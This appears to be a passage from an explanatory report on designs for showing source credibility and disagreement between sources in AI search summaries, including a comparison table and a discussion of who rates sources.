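A useful display would show why the sources conflict. *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?* (2026) uses a scheme that separates answers that are all correct, genuine differences of opinion or research findings, and outdated information. The reader should usually go by the newer page when two pages give different opening hours, but she should stay unsure when two good trials of vinegar disagree.

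*Contradiction to Consensus* (2026) checks a claim separately against PubMed (a database of medical research), Google and Wikipedia, and gives the model's confidence in each verdict. A summary that displayed these verdicts could show readers when web results support a remedy but the medical literature doesn't. The published tests of agreement concern the models' confidence, and nobody appears to have tested whether such a display helps readers.

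Few readers seem to raise conflicts unprompted. In the experiment with the invented AI Theta, participants could type a follow-up question. Kim and colleagues found that participants asked for sources in 17.5% of these questions and pointed out a gap or contradiction between the answer and its sources in 3.5%.

Reporting that sources disagree can create false balance. Some overviews about 15-minute cities have already presented a conspiracy theory as one side of a debate. "Sources disagree about vinegar" would be true if a health service and one forum user held different views, but it would make the forum user seem as credible as the health service.

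### Reminders at the moment of decision

All of these displays appear while someone is reading, but people may act on the advice weeks later. Research has shown that reminding people of a dubious source makes them discount its claims again. An AI assistant could give that reminder. If the woman asks it next month to order cider vinegar, it could mention that the idea came from one anonymous forum user.

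Nobody appears to have tested ways to show source quality inside AI summaries. The closest evidence is a study cited by *PaperTrail*, which found that simple disclaimers that stayed on the screen could reduce overreliance. Highlighting uncertain words or withholding a direct answer also reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down.

The reminder works only if the same product handles both the search and the decision, so it can't help her in a supermarket. The product would also have to keep a record linking her health searches to her later purchases, which many people would reasonably refuse.

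### The options compared

| Design | Cue restored | Evidence for it | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source named in the sentence | Speaker | Names changed belief in short claims | Unknown or wrong name |
| Kind of source and evidence stated | Speaker, doubt, type of document | No direct test | Longer text |
| Claim-by-claim matching | Omissions, missing support | Lower trust, no change in text kept | A weak source still counts as support |
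| Tracing to source passages | Original wording | Paraphrased extracts were easier to trace | Similar but irrelevant passages |
| Scoring by agreement | None; removes some bad sources | Much higher accuracy in built tests | Coordinated lies |
| Credibility labels | Reputation | No average effect in the field | Missing labels, less careful reading |
| Disagreement display | Conflict between sources | No reader test | False balance |
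| Reminder when deciding | Source, at a later time | An old persuasion experiment | Needs to track the reader |

For a claim like the vinegar tip, the second row looks the most promising.

### Who decides what is credible

Someone has to rate the sources before a summary can use labels or reputation weights. Professional ratings are less arbitrary than critics sometimes suggest. NewsGuard's journalists score news sites on nine criteria, and *Friends as Sensors* (2026) cites research showing that their ratings are stable and agree with other lists. Ordinary people's ratings also tend to correlate with those of professional fact-checkers.

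Each of these ratings applies to a whole site, and only a limited number of sites have one. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (2025) used a list of about 8,000 domains, put social media in a single "mixed" category and left unrated sites out of its calculations. A system like that could give CrampTalk the same label as a forum where doctors discuss cases, or no label.

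Another objection is political. One expert interviewed in *The Phase Model of Misinformation Interventions* (2025) said there is "no objective map to classify different sources". Another recalled a Facebook fact-checking effort that had treated Breitbart, a right-wing American news site, as trustworthy. A reader who thinks the raters are biased may ignore a warning or even take it as a recommendation.

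Raters can also disagree when sources are close in quality. For example, two of the measures that Xu and colleagues used differed very slightly on Google's overviews. Raters would presumably agree about Reuters and an anonymous forum, so disagreement matters mostly for sites of middling quality.

Software can rate individual pages, but it needs rules, which people can exploit. *SourceBench* (2026) scores pages from 1 to 5 on several criteria and gives any page less than a year old a 5 for freshness, so Germain's hot dog article would have earned that score the day he published it. A search company that rated pages itself would also have a conflict of interest. Google, for example, would be rating YouTube, which it owns, and publishers that have sued it.

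Describing a source avoids some of these disputes. People can check descriptions like "an anonymous forum post", "the manufacturer's own website" and "a trial with 40 patients" whatever their politics. But someone still has to choose which facts to mention. A summary could call the same organization a think tank, a research institute or an industry-funded group, and all three might be true.
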